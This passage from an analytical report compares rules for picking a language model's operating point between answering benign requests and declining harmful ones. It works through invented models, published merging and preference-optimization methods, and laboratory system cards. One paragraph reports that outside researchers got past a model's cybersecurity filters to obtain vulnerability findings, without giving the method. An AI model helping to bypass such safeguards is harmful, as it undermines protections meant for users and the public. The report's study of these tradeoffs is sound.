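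Reflex angles also depend on how closely the developer has sampled the front. If they test an adjustable model at a hundred settings, neighbouring points nearly coincide and a smooth front turns only slightly at each one, so small measurement errors can decide which turn looks sharpest. The *bend angle* avoids this by drawing the lines to the two ends of the front instead of to the neighbours. It also favours D, by 65.2 degrees to 64.3. Deb and Gupta suggest setting a minimum bend below which no point counts as a knee. This is sensible, but *Pareto sensitivity* notes that somebody has to choose the threshold, and that one set too high rules out useful points.

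Angles are an even weaker guide to preferences than distances are. Choosing a model by angle assumes that the angle reflects what the decision-maker cares about, but the angle changes with the scaling of the axes.

### Random weights

*Pareto sensitivity* and Li, Nie and colleagues both describe a method by Branke and colleagues that defines the knee by preferences instead of geometry. Suppose a model's utility to the decision-maker is a weighted sum of its normalized scores, but nobody knows λ, the weight on the first objective. At a given λ, the *marginal utility* of the model with the highest utility is its lead over the second-best model, and every other model's marginal utility is zero. A model's *expected marginal utility* is the average of its marginal utility over all values of λ from 0 to 1, each equally likely. The knee is the model with the highest average.

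This rule picks C, which has a value of 0.0043, compared with 0.0033 for D. Deb and Gupta's variant counts how often each model comes first. It also picks C, which comes first for about 25% of weights, compared with about 24% for D.

Expected marginal utility and the distance rule disagree even though both can start from the assumption that every λ is equally likely. Under that assumption, D has a higher average utility than C, 0.819 against 0.807. Expected marginal utility measures how much a decision-maker would lose if one model were removed from the list, so it is useful for deciding which models to keep on a shortlist but a poor guide to which one to deploy. If a developer accidentally listed C twice, neither copy would have any marginal utility, since the other could replace it, and the rule would switch from C to D.

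### Distance to the ideal point

Manhattan distance is one member of a family of distances. Zheng and Wang (2021), in *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, give the general form, which for normalized scores is

[ (w₁(1 − n₁(m)))ᵖ + … + (wₖ(1 − nₖ(m)))ᵖ ]^(1/p).

With equal weights, p = 1 gives Manhattan distance and p = 2 gives straight-line (Euclidean) distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest shortfall matters, which is the Chebyshev rule from the previous section.

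The choice of p determines how heavily imbalance between the objectives is penalized. Under p = 1, a gain of 0.2 on one objective exactly offsets a loss of 0.2 on the other, anywhere on the front. Under p = 2, large shortfalls count disproportionately, so falling from 0.5 to 0.4 is worse than falling from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the Chebyshev rule, improving an objective other than the worst one does not change the score. D wins under the last two rules, with a Euclidean distance of 0.259 against C's 0.301 and a largest shortfall of 0.208 against 0.282.

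Without normalization, an objective with a small numerical range can have almost no effect on distance to the ideal. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, compared selection rules on search-ranking models scored for quality and for seconds per document. Quality runs from 0 to 1, while the times were tiny fractions of a second. To four decimal places, each model's Euclidean distance equaled its shortfall in quality. The rule therefore chose a model that scored 0.5228 for quality over one that scored 0.5179 and was about eight times as fast.

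A knee rule that counted how often each model won under randomly drawn weights chose the fast model, but only narrowly. It had 107 wins, and its nearest rivals had 103 and 102, so a fresh draw of weights could easily have changed the result.

Paparella and colleagues also propose measuring the distance separately for each user or query, then combining the results. The ideal point may differ between users. Measuring separately keeps some information that an average loses, but someone has to set all the ideal points.

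### How far to extend the family

Removing G switched the equal-weight choice from D to C in the earlier normalization example. Most of the other rules here switch too, although G should not affect a choice between C and D, since few developers would deploy it. The table shows each rule's values for C and D on normalized scores. Higher is better in the first four rows and lower is better in the last three.

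| Rule | All seven: C, D | Choice | Without G: C, D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line | 0.434, 0.451 | D | 0.403, 0.378 | C |
| Reflex angle, degrees above 180 | 25.4, 26.1 | D | 30.9, 21.8 | C |
| Bend angle, degrees | 64.3, 65.2 | D | 59.7, 57.8 | C |
| Expected marginal utility | 0.0043, 0.0033 | C | 0.0066, 0.0036 | C |
| Manhattan distance to ideal | 0.386, 0.362 | D | 0.430, 0.465 | C |
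| Euclidean distance to ideal | 0.301, 0.259 | D | 0.311, 0.358 | C |
| Chebyshev distance to ideal | 0.282, 0.208 | D | 0.263, 0.333 | C |

The distance rule's choice depends on G because C and D differ by 5 points on each objective, so the objective with the shorter range decides between them. With G, harmful requests have the shorter range (39 points, against 48 for benign requests), and D wins. Without G, benign requests have the shorter range (30 points against 38), and C wins by 1.57 to 1.54.

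Extending the family at the other end has a similar effect. If a developer adds to the original seven a model that answers every request, including harmful ones, that model scores (100, 0). The range for harmful requests grows to 99 points, and C wins by 1.75 to 1.70. If the developer also adds a model that refuses every request, scoring (0, 100), C and D tie.

This matters in practice because the ends of a tradeoff family are often arbitrary. The developer of an adjustable model decides which settings to test, and testing extreme ones takes little extra work. One team might sample the whole range, while another might stop where the answers become useless. Both could apply the same rule to the same technology and deploy different models. A developer who already preferred C could also get it by leaving G out, and nothing in the published result would look wrong.

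As a precaution, the developer can fix the ends of the family before seeing which model wins, for a reason unrelated to geometry, such as the lowest answer rate acceptable for the product. They can also repeat the calculation with different ends and report whether the choice changes. If the choice changes, as it does here, the scores alone are not enough to choose a model.

### Smooth fronts, straight fronts and several knees

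These rules return a corner even when the front has none. A quarter-circle front, n₁² + n₂² = 1, curves equally everywhere, yet the distance rule picks its midpoint, (0.71, 0.71). On any smooth front that bulges outward, the rule selects the point where the slope is −1, meaning that one normalized unit of the first objective trades for one of the second.

*Pareto sensitivity* proposes a measure intended to be closer to the verbal definition. For each point, it is the largest gain on one objective per unit lost on another, over all moves to other options. The knee is the point where this largest ratio is smallest, so any move away from it gains relatively little for what is lost. The ratio is 1.23 for C (moving to D) and 0.81 for D (moving to C), so this method also picks D, and again only while G is among the options. The definition works for any number of objectives and can place the knee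 near an end of the front. But the practical version needs first and second derivatives of smooth objectives, and the theory behind it assumes strictly convex ones. Neither is realistic for a language model's refusal rate. The ratio also depends on the scale of each objective, so the problem of units remains.

Chiu and colleagues work out what their rule does on fronts of other shapes. If the front is a straight line, every point ties. If it bends inward, the rule returns both extremes, which is odd for a method meant to find a compromise.

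Straight fronts may not be rare. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to act as agents that use software tools. The tasks came from a benchmark of 144 with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut trained the agents for safety, helpfulness, one and then the other, or both together, and compared each result with its starting model. Gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both together only produced another point near the same line.

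Results like these barely have a knee. A distance rule would still pick a model, quite possibly the one that measurement error had pushed farthest from the line. The line shows only what this training achieved. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training data, scored about 2.5 or higher on both objectives according to one of the two scoring models. Plaut used one training method on small models and had less data for the combined objective, so a better method might have produced a front with a clear knee. A developer facing a straight front should probably put more effort into training before choosing a point.

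Some fronts have several knees. Suppose five models have normalized scores of (1, 0), (0.95, 0.45), (0.75, 0.50), (0.50, 0.85) and (0, 1). The second and fourth both stick out, with sums of 1.40 and 1.35, but they favour different objectives. The distance rule returns only the second. Li, Nie and colleagues' method for such fronts compares each solution's normalized total only with those of its neighbours and keeps every local winner, so someone still has to choose from the resulting shortlist. On 134 artificial test problems, it matched five earlier methods when there was one knee and did better when there were many.

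### More than two objectives

Reflex and bend angles work only with two objectives. The distance rule extends to more by replacing the line with a flat surface through the best point on each objective, and the distances to the ideal extend unchanged. Li, Nie and colleagues report that expected marginal utility distinguishes solutions less well as objectives are added. They also question whether any such formula is needed with only two objectives, since people can choose by looking at the chart.

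With three or more objectives, small gains on several can add up to more than a large loss on one. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a move that loses 20% of the range on one objective and gains 15% on each of two others. Under their rule, this is a net improvement of 10%. If the first objective were declining requests for help with weapons and the others were tone and brevity, many people would refuse the trade.

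The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the objectives. Among the six models without G, the Manhattan rule picks C. If the developer splits harmful requests into two categories, such as fraud and hacking, and every model scores the same on each as it did on the whole, then declining harmful requests gets two thirds of the total weight and D wins by 2.40 to 2.31. The Chebyshev rule avoids this problem because repeating an objective does not change the largest shortfall.

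Ranges also become harder to establish. Paparella and colleagues note that the nadir point can be difficult to find even for simple problems, and an error in it changes the exchange rates between objectives in every rule that normalizes by range.

### The case for a default

Someone may still have to choose when no decision-maker is available, which Zheng and Wang say is the usual situation in recommender systems. In their view, one can then only "guess" at the best solution, and a knee is a reasonable guess because moving away from it loses more than it gains. Paparella and colleagues add that people often do not know how to weigh objectives and may struggle to compare complicated options, whereas a formula is consistent. Li, Nie and colleagues argue more modestly that too many options lower the quality of decisions and that a few knees make a manageable shortlist.

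A sharp knee is also a good default because people with very different preferences would choose it. If a single model at (93, 93) replaced C and D, it would have the highest weighted sum of raw scores for any weight on benign requests between about 0.19 and 0.83. In the original family, C has the highest sum only between 0.50 and 0.77, and D only between 0.27 and 0.50. With the sharp knee, a developer could therefore misjudge the weights badly and still deploy the right model.

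Some distance rules can be justified even without a sharp knee. Suppose again that the absent decision-maker's preferences are a weighted sum of normalized scores with unknown weights. A model's regret is how far its total falls short of the best model's. Regret is greatest when all the weight is on one objective, where it equals the model's shortfall on that objective. The Chebyshev rule therefore picks the model with the smallest worst-case regret, which is 0.21 for D and 0.28 for C. If all weightings are equally likely, the Manhattan rule picks the model with the smallest average regret.

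These arguments are reasonable when developers have no basis for choosing weights. But developers usually know something about who uses the model and what a wrong answer could lead to, and a rule that treats all weights alike ignores this information.

*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Framework for Non-linear System Identification* (Hafiz, Swain and Mendes, 2019) uses the Manhattan rule to choose among mathematical models of physical and simulated systems, with each model scored on prediction error and number of terms. A default is easier to defend there than in alignment. On benchmark systems whose true equations are known, researchers can check whether the selected model has the right terms, but no such check exists for the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

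### Units and stakes

The distance rule picks the same model whether scores are in percentages or fractions, or in dollars or cents, but it can pick a different one if the new scale changes which improvements count as equal. On the percentage scale, raising the share of harmful requests declined from 60% to 62% counts the same as raising it from 96% to 98%. But the second improvement halves the share of harmful requests answered, from 4% to 2%, while the first reduces it only from 40% to 38%.

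A safety team might reasonably treat each halving of harm as an equal step, which means measuring harm on a logarithmic scale. Without G, the rule then picks D, by 1.25 to 1.24, whereas it picked C on the percentage scale. Both scales describe the same test results, so choosing between them requires a view about the real-world effects of the harmful answers.

The relative number of benign and harmful requests also matters. Suppose a service receives a million benign requests and 10,000 harmful ones. Moving from C to D refuses another 50,000 benign requests and prevents 500 harmful answers, which is 100 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If the two kinds of request were equally common, it would be one. The knee is the same in both cases because the percentages are the same.

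Refusal rates also don't reflect the severity of the harm prevented. A hundred needless refusals may be justified if they prevent one set of working instructions for a nerve agent, but not if they prevent one insult. A rule based only on the shape of the front can't distinguish these cases, so a knee point alone should not decide a safety tradeoff.

### Whether people prefer knees

Much of the literature treats the appeal of knees as obvious. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) calls them good tradeoffs and "thus naturally more of interest" to the decision-maker. It cites many studies that favour knees, but these only show what researchers chose to look for. The review also notes that decision-makers fairly often want an extreme, such as a web service with low delay and a high price.

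No published experiment seems to have shown people a front and tested whether they choose the knee more often than other points. The 134 test problems used by Li, Nie and colleagues measure only how well a method finds knees.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people the seven models with and without G and see whether their choices move from D to C, as most of the rules predict. Their choices may not move, because people tend to adjust their weights too little when ranges change. Researchers could also vary the description of the harm while keeping the scores fixed. If people's choices changed with the description, no knee rule could explain the change.

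### A "balanced" setting in model merging

In published work on language models, researchers often choose an operating point less formally than any of these rules would require. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes search algorithms that produce a front of merged models, from which practitioners then select one. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of such a selection.

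SafeMERGE repairs models that have become less safe after fine-tuning for a task such as school mathematics. It compares each layer's fine-tuning update with a direction that represents safety training. If the similarity falls below a threshold τ, the method blends that layer with the corresponding layer of a safety-tuned model. Raising τ blends more layers, which makes the model safer but eventually worse at its task. A second setting controls how much of the safety-tuned layer goes into each blend.

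Djuhera and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and concluded that values around 0.7 give "the most balanced trade-off". The best value ranged from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1. They warn that the threshold cannot be chosen in isolation because it depends on the blending weight. In effect, they looked for the knee by eye, since they do not define balance with a formula or say how much accuracy a given reduction in harm is worth.

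Most of the improvement required no formula. On the mathematics task, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the prompts in one safety test. The merged model gave harmful answers to 8.8%, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.50% compared with 78.24%. The merged model dominates the fine-tuned one on these two measures, so anyone who cares about either should prefer it. With Llama-2, harmful answers fell from 27.8% to 7.5% and accuracy fell from 27.37% to 26.96%, a small loss that few would object to.

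A harder choice is whether to use a different way of merging Llama-2, which reduced harmful answers further, to 5.8%, but lowered accuracy to 26.46%. Djuhera and colleagues preferred the simpler method because the alternative did badly on other models and tasks. That is a good reason for a general recommendation, but a developer deploying only this model would have to decide whether a 1.7-point reduction in harmful answers is worth losing half a point of accuracy, and can't settle that by calling one of the settings balanced.

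## Choosing by limits and costs

Developers can pick a model from the front using information that the test scores don't contain. A requirement, such as a minimum share of harmful requests that the model must decline, can be enough. So can an estimate of how often harmful requests arrive and how much damage a wrong answer does.

### Setting a minimum

The simplest rule is to set a minimum on one objective and, among the models that meet it, pick the one that does best on the other. If a developer requires a model to decline at least 95% of harmful requests, E, F and G qualify, and E answers the largest share of benign requests. If the developer instead requires a model to answer at least 90% of benign requests, A, B and C qualify, and C declines the largest share of harmful ones.

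The main weakness of the knee rules was that their choice depended on how far the family extends. Neither choice here does, so removing G or adding a model that refuses everything would not change them. A minimum can also select a model that no weighted sum can. With a minimum of 89% on harmful requests, the extra model at (90, 90) would be selected because it answers more benign requests than D.

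Some combinations of minimums rule out every model or leave more than one. None of the seven models both declines 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of benign ones, so a developer who wants both has to train a better model or relax a requirement. If both minimums are 85%, C and D qualify, and the developer still has to choose between them.

With more objectives, developers can set limits on some and weight the others, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does. This suits objectives of very unequal importance. For example, if developers set a minimum for how reliably the model declines requests for help with weapons, they couldn't go below it to get better tone and brevity.

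### Training to a minimum

Developers can also build the minimum into training. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, call their version MOPO, and it also forms a chapter of the December 2025 thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. It learns from pairs of answers that annotators have compared on each objective separately. The model π is trained to

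maximize the average of p(y beats y′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

subject to the average of qₖ(y beats y′) ≥ bₖ for every secondary objective k.

Here p is the probability that an annotator prefers the model's answer y to a comparison answer y′ on the primary objective. qₖ is the same probability on secondary objective k, and bₖ is the limit for that objective. The KL term again keeps the model close to a reference model π₀, and τ sets how strongly.

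A limit of 0.6 on harmlessness therefore means that annotators must prefer the model's answers to the comparison answers 60% of the time on that objective, not that the model declines 60% of harmful requests. A developer who has promised a certain refusal rate would have to test different values of bₖ to find one that achieves it. The limits that Agnihotri and colleagues use are not much easier to interpret than weights, which they reasonably object to because nobody knows what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply.

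Limits are also more sensitive to measurement error than the quantity being maximized. Errors in p do little harm as long as better answers still rank above worse ones, but whether a limit is met depends on the estimated value itself. MOPO therefore applies each limit to a pessimistic estimate of qₖ.

The weakest part of the method is how it sets its limits. Agnihotri and colleagues write that exact values are unknown in practice, so the algorithm regularly resets each limit to a fixed fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. If that version scored 0.60 and the fraction is 0.9, the new limit is 0.54. If a later version scores only 0.54 and is used for the next reset, the limit falls to 0.486. This may be sensible for training, but a customer or regulator could not rely on such a limit as a requirement.

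In a test with three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM, a method that takes the user's weights as input, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. Neither model dominates the other, because PARM's scored higher on harmlessness but lower on the other two objectives.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

To enforce its limits, MOPO gives each one a multiplier, a number λ that sets the penalty for missing it. Write f₁(m) for the percentage of benign requests that model m answers, f₂(m) for the percentage of harmful requests it declines, and L for the minimum on the second. For a given λ, the algorithm looks for the model with the highest

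f₁(m) + λ(f₂(m) − L).

Since λL is the same for every model, this amounts to maximizing f₁ + λf₂, which is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on benign requests and λ/(1 + λ) on harmful ones. The multiplier sets the exchange rate between the two objectives, so at λ = 2, one more point of harmful requests declined is worth two points of benign requests answered. The developer chooses L, and the algorithm finds λ by raising it when f₂ is below L and lowering it when f₂ is above L.

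With a minimum of 95%, suppose the search starts at λ = 1. C and D tie, and both miss the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 2, D ranks first but declines only 93%, so λ rises again. Above 2.67, E ranks first with 96%, so λ falls until D ranks first again. With only seven models, the search would switch between D and E indefinitely. Sending a third of conversations to D and the rest to E would meet the limit exactly and answer 82.7% of benign requests, against 80% for E alone. A model in training can change more gradually, but *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* warns that multiplier methods often oscillate or fail to keep within their limits.

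*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies multipliers while the model writes an answer, without retraining it. It fixes the multiplier on the main reward at 1, so every other multiplier is an exchange rate against that reward.

Comparing neighbours on the front gives the exchange rates at which the choice changes. Moving from B to C gives up 3 points on benign requests and gains 10 on harmful ones, so it is worthwhile if one point of harmful requests declined is worth more than 0.3 points of benign requests answered. Moving from C to D gives up 5 points to gain 5, a rate of 1. Moving from D to E gives up 8 to gain 3, a rate of 2.67, and moving from E to F gives up 12 to gain 2, a rate of 6. C is therefore best when the exchange rate is between 0.3 and 1, D between 1 and 2.67, and E between 2.67 and 6. Comparing neighbours is enough because each step down the list has a higher rate than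 the one before.

These bands are easier to use than a precise weight, since a decision-maker only has to say which band seems right. They also help check a limit by showing the exchange rate it implies. Requiring 95% on harmful requests selects E, which is best only if the exchange rate is at least 2.67. Requiring 90% on benign requests selects C, which implies a rate of 1 or less. Both requirements sound reasonable, but a person who would accept either one has not yet decided how much a harmful answer matters.

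### Where limits come from

A company's content policy is an obvious source for a minimum. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a training approach called safe-completions, which aims to "maximize helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints". Training judges whether the answer is safe, not whether the user's intentions are good. OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. To turn such a policy into a minimum, somebody has to decide how often a model may break it, because every model sometimes does.

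A limit can also come from the previous model. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's results on harmful requests with those of four recent Claude models, not with a stated minimum score. A limit of "no worse than the last model" is easy to explain and check, but it carries over whatever balance between objectives the last model had.

When a limit is just a round number, small changes to it can matter a great deal. A minimum of 93% on harmful requests selects D. Any minimum from 94% to 96% selects E, which answers 8 percentage points fewer of the benign requests, and 97% selects F, which answers another 12 points fewer. Few people could defend 94% over 93% on principle. Before adopting a limit, a developer should check which models the nearby limits would select and how many benign requests each one answers.

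With a strict cutoff, a small measurement error can also change which model is chosen. On a test of 500 harmful prompts, E will score below 95% about one time in ten, even though its true rate is 96%. The developer would then probably deploy F, which would needlessly refuse many more benign requests. D, which should fail, will pass roughly one time in twenty. Requiring a model to clear the limit by the full margin of error reduces false passes but increases false failures. E would need to be tested on about 1,500 prompts for a score of 96% to clear the 95% limit by that margin.

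A limit is still a good choice when a developer has made a commitment that others need to verify, or when going below a certain level would be unacceptable whatever the gain elsewhere. It is a poor way to express a preference that is a matter of degree, because a model that misses a safety limit by a tenth of a point is rejected however helpful it is, and any safety beyond the limit counts only to break ties.

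### Minimizing expected cost

The expected-cost rule needs two numbers from outside the test: the share of requests that are harmful, h, and the *cost ratio* r, which is how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. With the scores written as fractions, the expected cost per request, counted in needless refusals, is

(1 − h)(1 − f₁(m)) + h · r · (1 − f₂(m)).

Suppose 2% of requests are harmful. Of every 10,000 requests, 9,800 are benign and 200 are harmful. Model C needlessly refuses 7% of the benign ones, or 686, and answers 12% of the harmful ones, or 24. At a cost ratio of 20, its total is 686 + 20 × 24 = 1,166. The table gives the totals for all seven models.

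| Model | Benign refused | Harmful answered | Cost at r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 100 | r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 | 80 | 996 | 1,796 | 8,196 | 16,196 |
| B | 392 | 44 | **832** | 1,272 | 4,792 | 9,192 |
| C | 686 | 24 | 926 | **1,166** | 3,086 | 5,486 |
| D | 1,176 | 14 | 1,316 | 1,456 | **2,576** | 3,976 |
| E | 1,960 | 8 | 2,040 | 2,120 | 2,760 | **3,560** |
| F | 3,136 | 4 | 3,176 | 3,216 | 3,536 | 3,936 |
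| G | 4,900 | 2 | 4,920 | 4,940 | 5,100 | 5,300 |

A ratio of 10 selects B, 20 selects C, 100 selects D and 200 selects E.

This is also a weighted sum, with an exchange rate of hr/(1 − h). When 2% of requests are harmful, the rate is r/49, so multiplying the bands by 49 gives the cost ratios at which each model is best: about 15 to 49 for C, 49 to 131 for D, and 131 to 294 for E. The boundary between C and D is at 49 because replacing C with D adds 49 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevents.

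The share of harmful requests matters as much as the cost ratio. At a ratio of 200, lowering that share from 2% to 0.2% changes the choice from E to C. Developers therefore have a reason to treat groups of users differently when their shares differ. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. If 20% of the flagged users' requests were harmful, against 2% for everyone else, a cost ratio of 20 would select E for flagged users and C for the rest, with no change in how anyone values a harmful answer.

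A rough estimate of the ratio can be enough. Suppose a team agrees only that the ratio is between 20 and 200. D then costs at most 416 more per 10,000 requests than the best model for the true ratio, compared with at most 954 more for E and 1,926 more for C. D is the safest choice for this team, although it is not the best model at either end of the range.

### Why harm costs are hard to state

Often a team could not defend even that range, because the average harm depends on events too rare to measure. Most harmful answers probably do little damage, but a very few might do an enormous amount. Suppose a typical harmful answer is as bad as 10 needless refusals, but one in 10,000 is as bad as a million. The average is then about 110, and the team would choose D. If only one in 100,000 is that bad, the average is about 20 and the team would choose C, but no test of ordinary size could distinguish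 the two cases.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a decision of this kind. The company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but did it because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". This is an expected-cost argument, but Anthropic gives no probability or cost for the catastrophe, so readers can't use the argument to judge whether the filters should have blocked half as much.

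Even the label "harmful" is uncertain in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People with bad intentions also have reason to present their work as ordinary research, and can do so, which means a developer has to estimate what share of similar-looking requests come from them.

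The harm an answer does also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concerns a technique that Amazon researchers used to get past the model's cybersecurity filters and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so these answers probably gave attackers little new. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. If Anthropic had counted only the added harm, it might have decided against the new filter.

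Some responses that count as failures in a safety test may do good. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and says that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Multiplying the number of failures by a single large harm estimate would therefore exaggerate the damage.

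Needless refusals also vary in how much harm they do. When Fable 5's biology filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers instead. This is a minor inconvenience for someone asking about a blood test, but it may make the better model useless to a scientist developing a drug. The cost ratio also has to compare losses to different groups, because the people affected by these refusals are not the people a weapon would harm.

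The calculation is still useful because developers who refuse to name a cost ratio imply one when they choose a model, and the bands show roughly what it is. But they should treat the result as a check on their judgment, and use separate ratios for harms as different as insults and biological weapons.

### What laboratories publish

Anthropic publishes both error rates these rules require. Its tests for Fable 5.1 use harmful prompts and benign prompts on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. For each model, dividing the extra refusals under the claude.ai system prompt by the gain in harmless responses gives the exchange rate between the two.

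| Claude model | Gain in harmless responses (points) | Extra refusals of benign prompts (points) | Refusal points per harmless point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4.86 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Opus 5 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Fable 5 | 2.60 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.53 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

If 2% of requests were harmful and the test rates held in use, the prompt would be worthwhile at cost ratios above about 3.4 for Fable 5.1 and about 18 for Sonnet 5. The true thresholds are probably lower, because most benign requests are not about sensitive subjects and a model is less likely to refuse them.

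These figures don't show why Anthropic chose this prompt, since the results cover only the model with and without it. They also don't describe the finished product, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. A reader therefore can't add the requests that the filters would block to those the model refused.

Information about the filters is less complete. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign. The company made this safety margin larger than in any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The post gives no rate for the extra false alarms from the new filter.

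By August, a retrained biology filter had cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of this reduction may come from a better filter rather than a decision to accept more risk, because Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and training data to separate benign from dangerous requests more accurately. Anthropic also says the filter still generally triggers on harmful content. But its diagram of the old and new boundaries has no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up. Anthropic names one alternative it rejected, delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

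The Fable 5.1 system card comes closer to showing a choice. It compares the cybersecurity filters with those of earlier models on the share of harmful examples caught and the share of defensive work blocked. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Its filters score at the ceiling on the harmful examples, so that test cannot show what the wider safety margin adds. Anthropic kept the split between public and vetted users in its latest release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

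OpenAI says its earlier standard tests for disallowed content had also become relatively saturated, so its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports results on difficult conversations drawn from real use. Harder tests are better for comparing models, but their failure rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, so they can't be used directly in an expected-cost calculation.

In the same card, OpenAI plots performance at different levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does, instead of giving a single score. This format would also suit refusals well. For a model with an adjustable refusal boundary, a developer could plot wrongly refused requests against wrongly answered ones and mark the setting it chose. Readers could then work out how many more requests the model would wrongly answer for each wrong refusal avoided.

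Measuring both wrongly refused and wrongly answered requests can still miss something users care about. At first, some of Fable 5's safeguards did not tell users when they were triggered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards could be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with very few false alarms. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible, although it expected more false alarms as a result. Judged only by the two error rates, the invisible version might well have looked like the better choice.

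## Asking people for weights

Developers often have no defensible cost estimate from which to set an exchange rate between objectives. They can instead ask the decision-maker questions and calculate weights from the answers. Decision analysts have done this since the 1970s, and experiments since then have found several ways that the form of a question changes the answer. The evidence comes from choices about things like cars, jobs and apartments rather than language models, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

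### A value function for each objective

Most of these procedures rest on *multi-attribute value theory* (MAVT), which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed in the 1970s. It gives each model a total value

V(m) = w₁v₁(f₁(m)) + w₂v₂(f₂(m)) + … + wₖvₖ(fₖ(m)).

Each *value function* vᵢ converts a score on objective i into a number from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. The weights again sum to one. The normalized scores in earlier sections are a special case in which every value function is a straight line, so each percentage point counts the same at every score level.

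*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) lists two conditions for adding values up in this way. The first is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that a person's preferences over any group of objectives do not depend on the levels of the other objectives. The second is *difference independence*, which means that how much a person values an improvement on one objective does not depend on the levels of the others.

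These conditions can fail for AI models. Suppose the third objective is skill in biology. A decision-maker might give up one point of benign requests answered to gain one point of harmful requests declined if the model knows little biology, but give up five points for the same gain if the model could help someone make a pathogen. No fixed set of weights describes that preference.

An analyst can test for this by finding two options that a person likes equally, changing a third objective to the same new level in both, and asking whether the person still likes them equally. If not, the analyst needs a different formula, such as one that multiplies values together. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) used this test.

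### Midvalue splitting

A common way to find a value function is *midvalue splitting*. The seven invented models decline between 60% and 99% of harmful requests, so 60% has a value of 0 and 99% a value of 1. The analyst then asks the decision-maker for a level x between them such that they would give up as many answered benign requests to go from 60% to x as to go from x to 99%.

If the answer is 91%, that level has a value of 0.5. Asking the same question about the range from 60% to 91% gives the level worth 0.25, say 80%, and asking it about the range from 91% to 99% gives the level worth 0.75, say 95%. As a check, the analyst asks whether going from 80% to 91% is worth as much as going from 91% to 95%. If it isn't, the decision-maker revises the first answer. The analyst then draws straight lines between the points, which gives D, at 93%, a value of 0.625 and E, at 96%, a value of 0.813.

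The shape of the value functions can change the choice of model. With equal weights, E beats D by 0.719 to 0.708 when only the value function for benign requests is a straight line, whereas D won when both were straight.

An analyst should ask for the reason behind an answer like 91%. Someone who thinks every harmful answer is equally bad should say 79.5%, the middle of the range. Someone who counts each halving of harmful answers as an equal step should say about 94%, because cutting harmful answers from 40% to 6.3% is the same proportional reduction as cutting them from 6.3% to 1%.

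### Three ways to ask for weights

In *direct rating*, the decision-maker is asked to score the importance of each objective, without reference to the available models. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes a version called SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique). The decision-maker ranks the objectives, gives the least important one 10 points and gives the others more. Each objective's weight is its score divided by the total. If answering benign requests gets 10 and declining harmful ones gets 30, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

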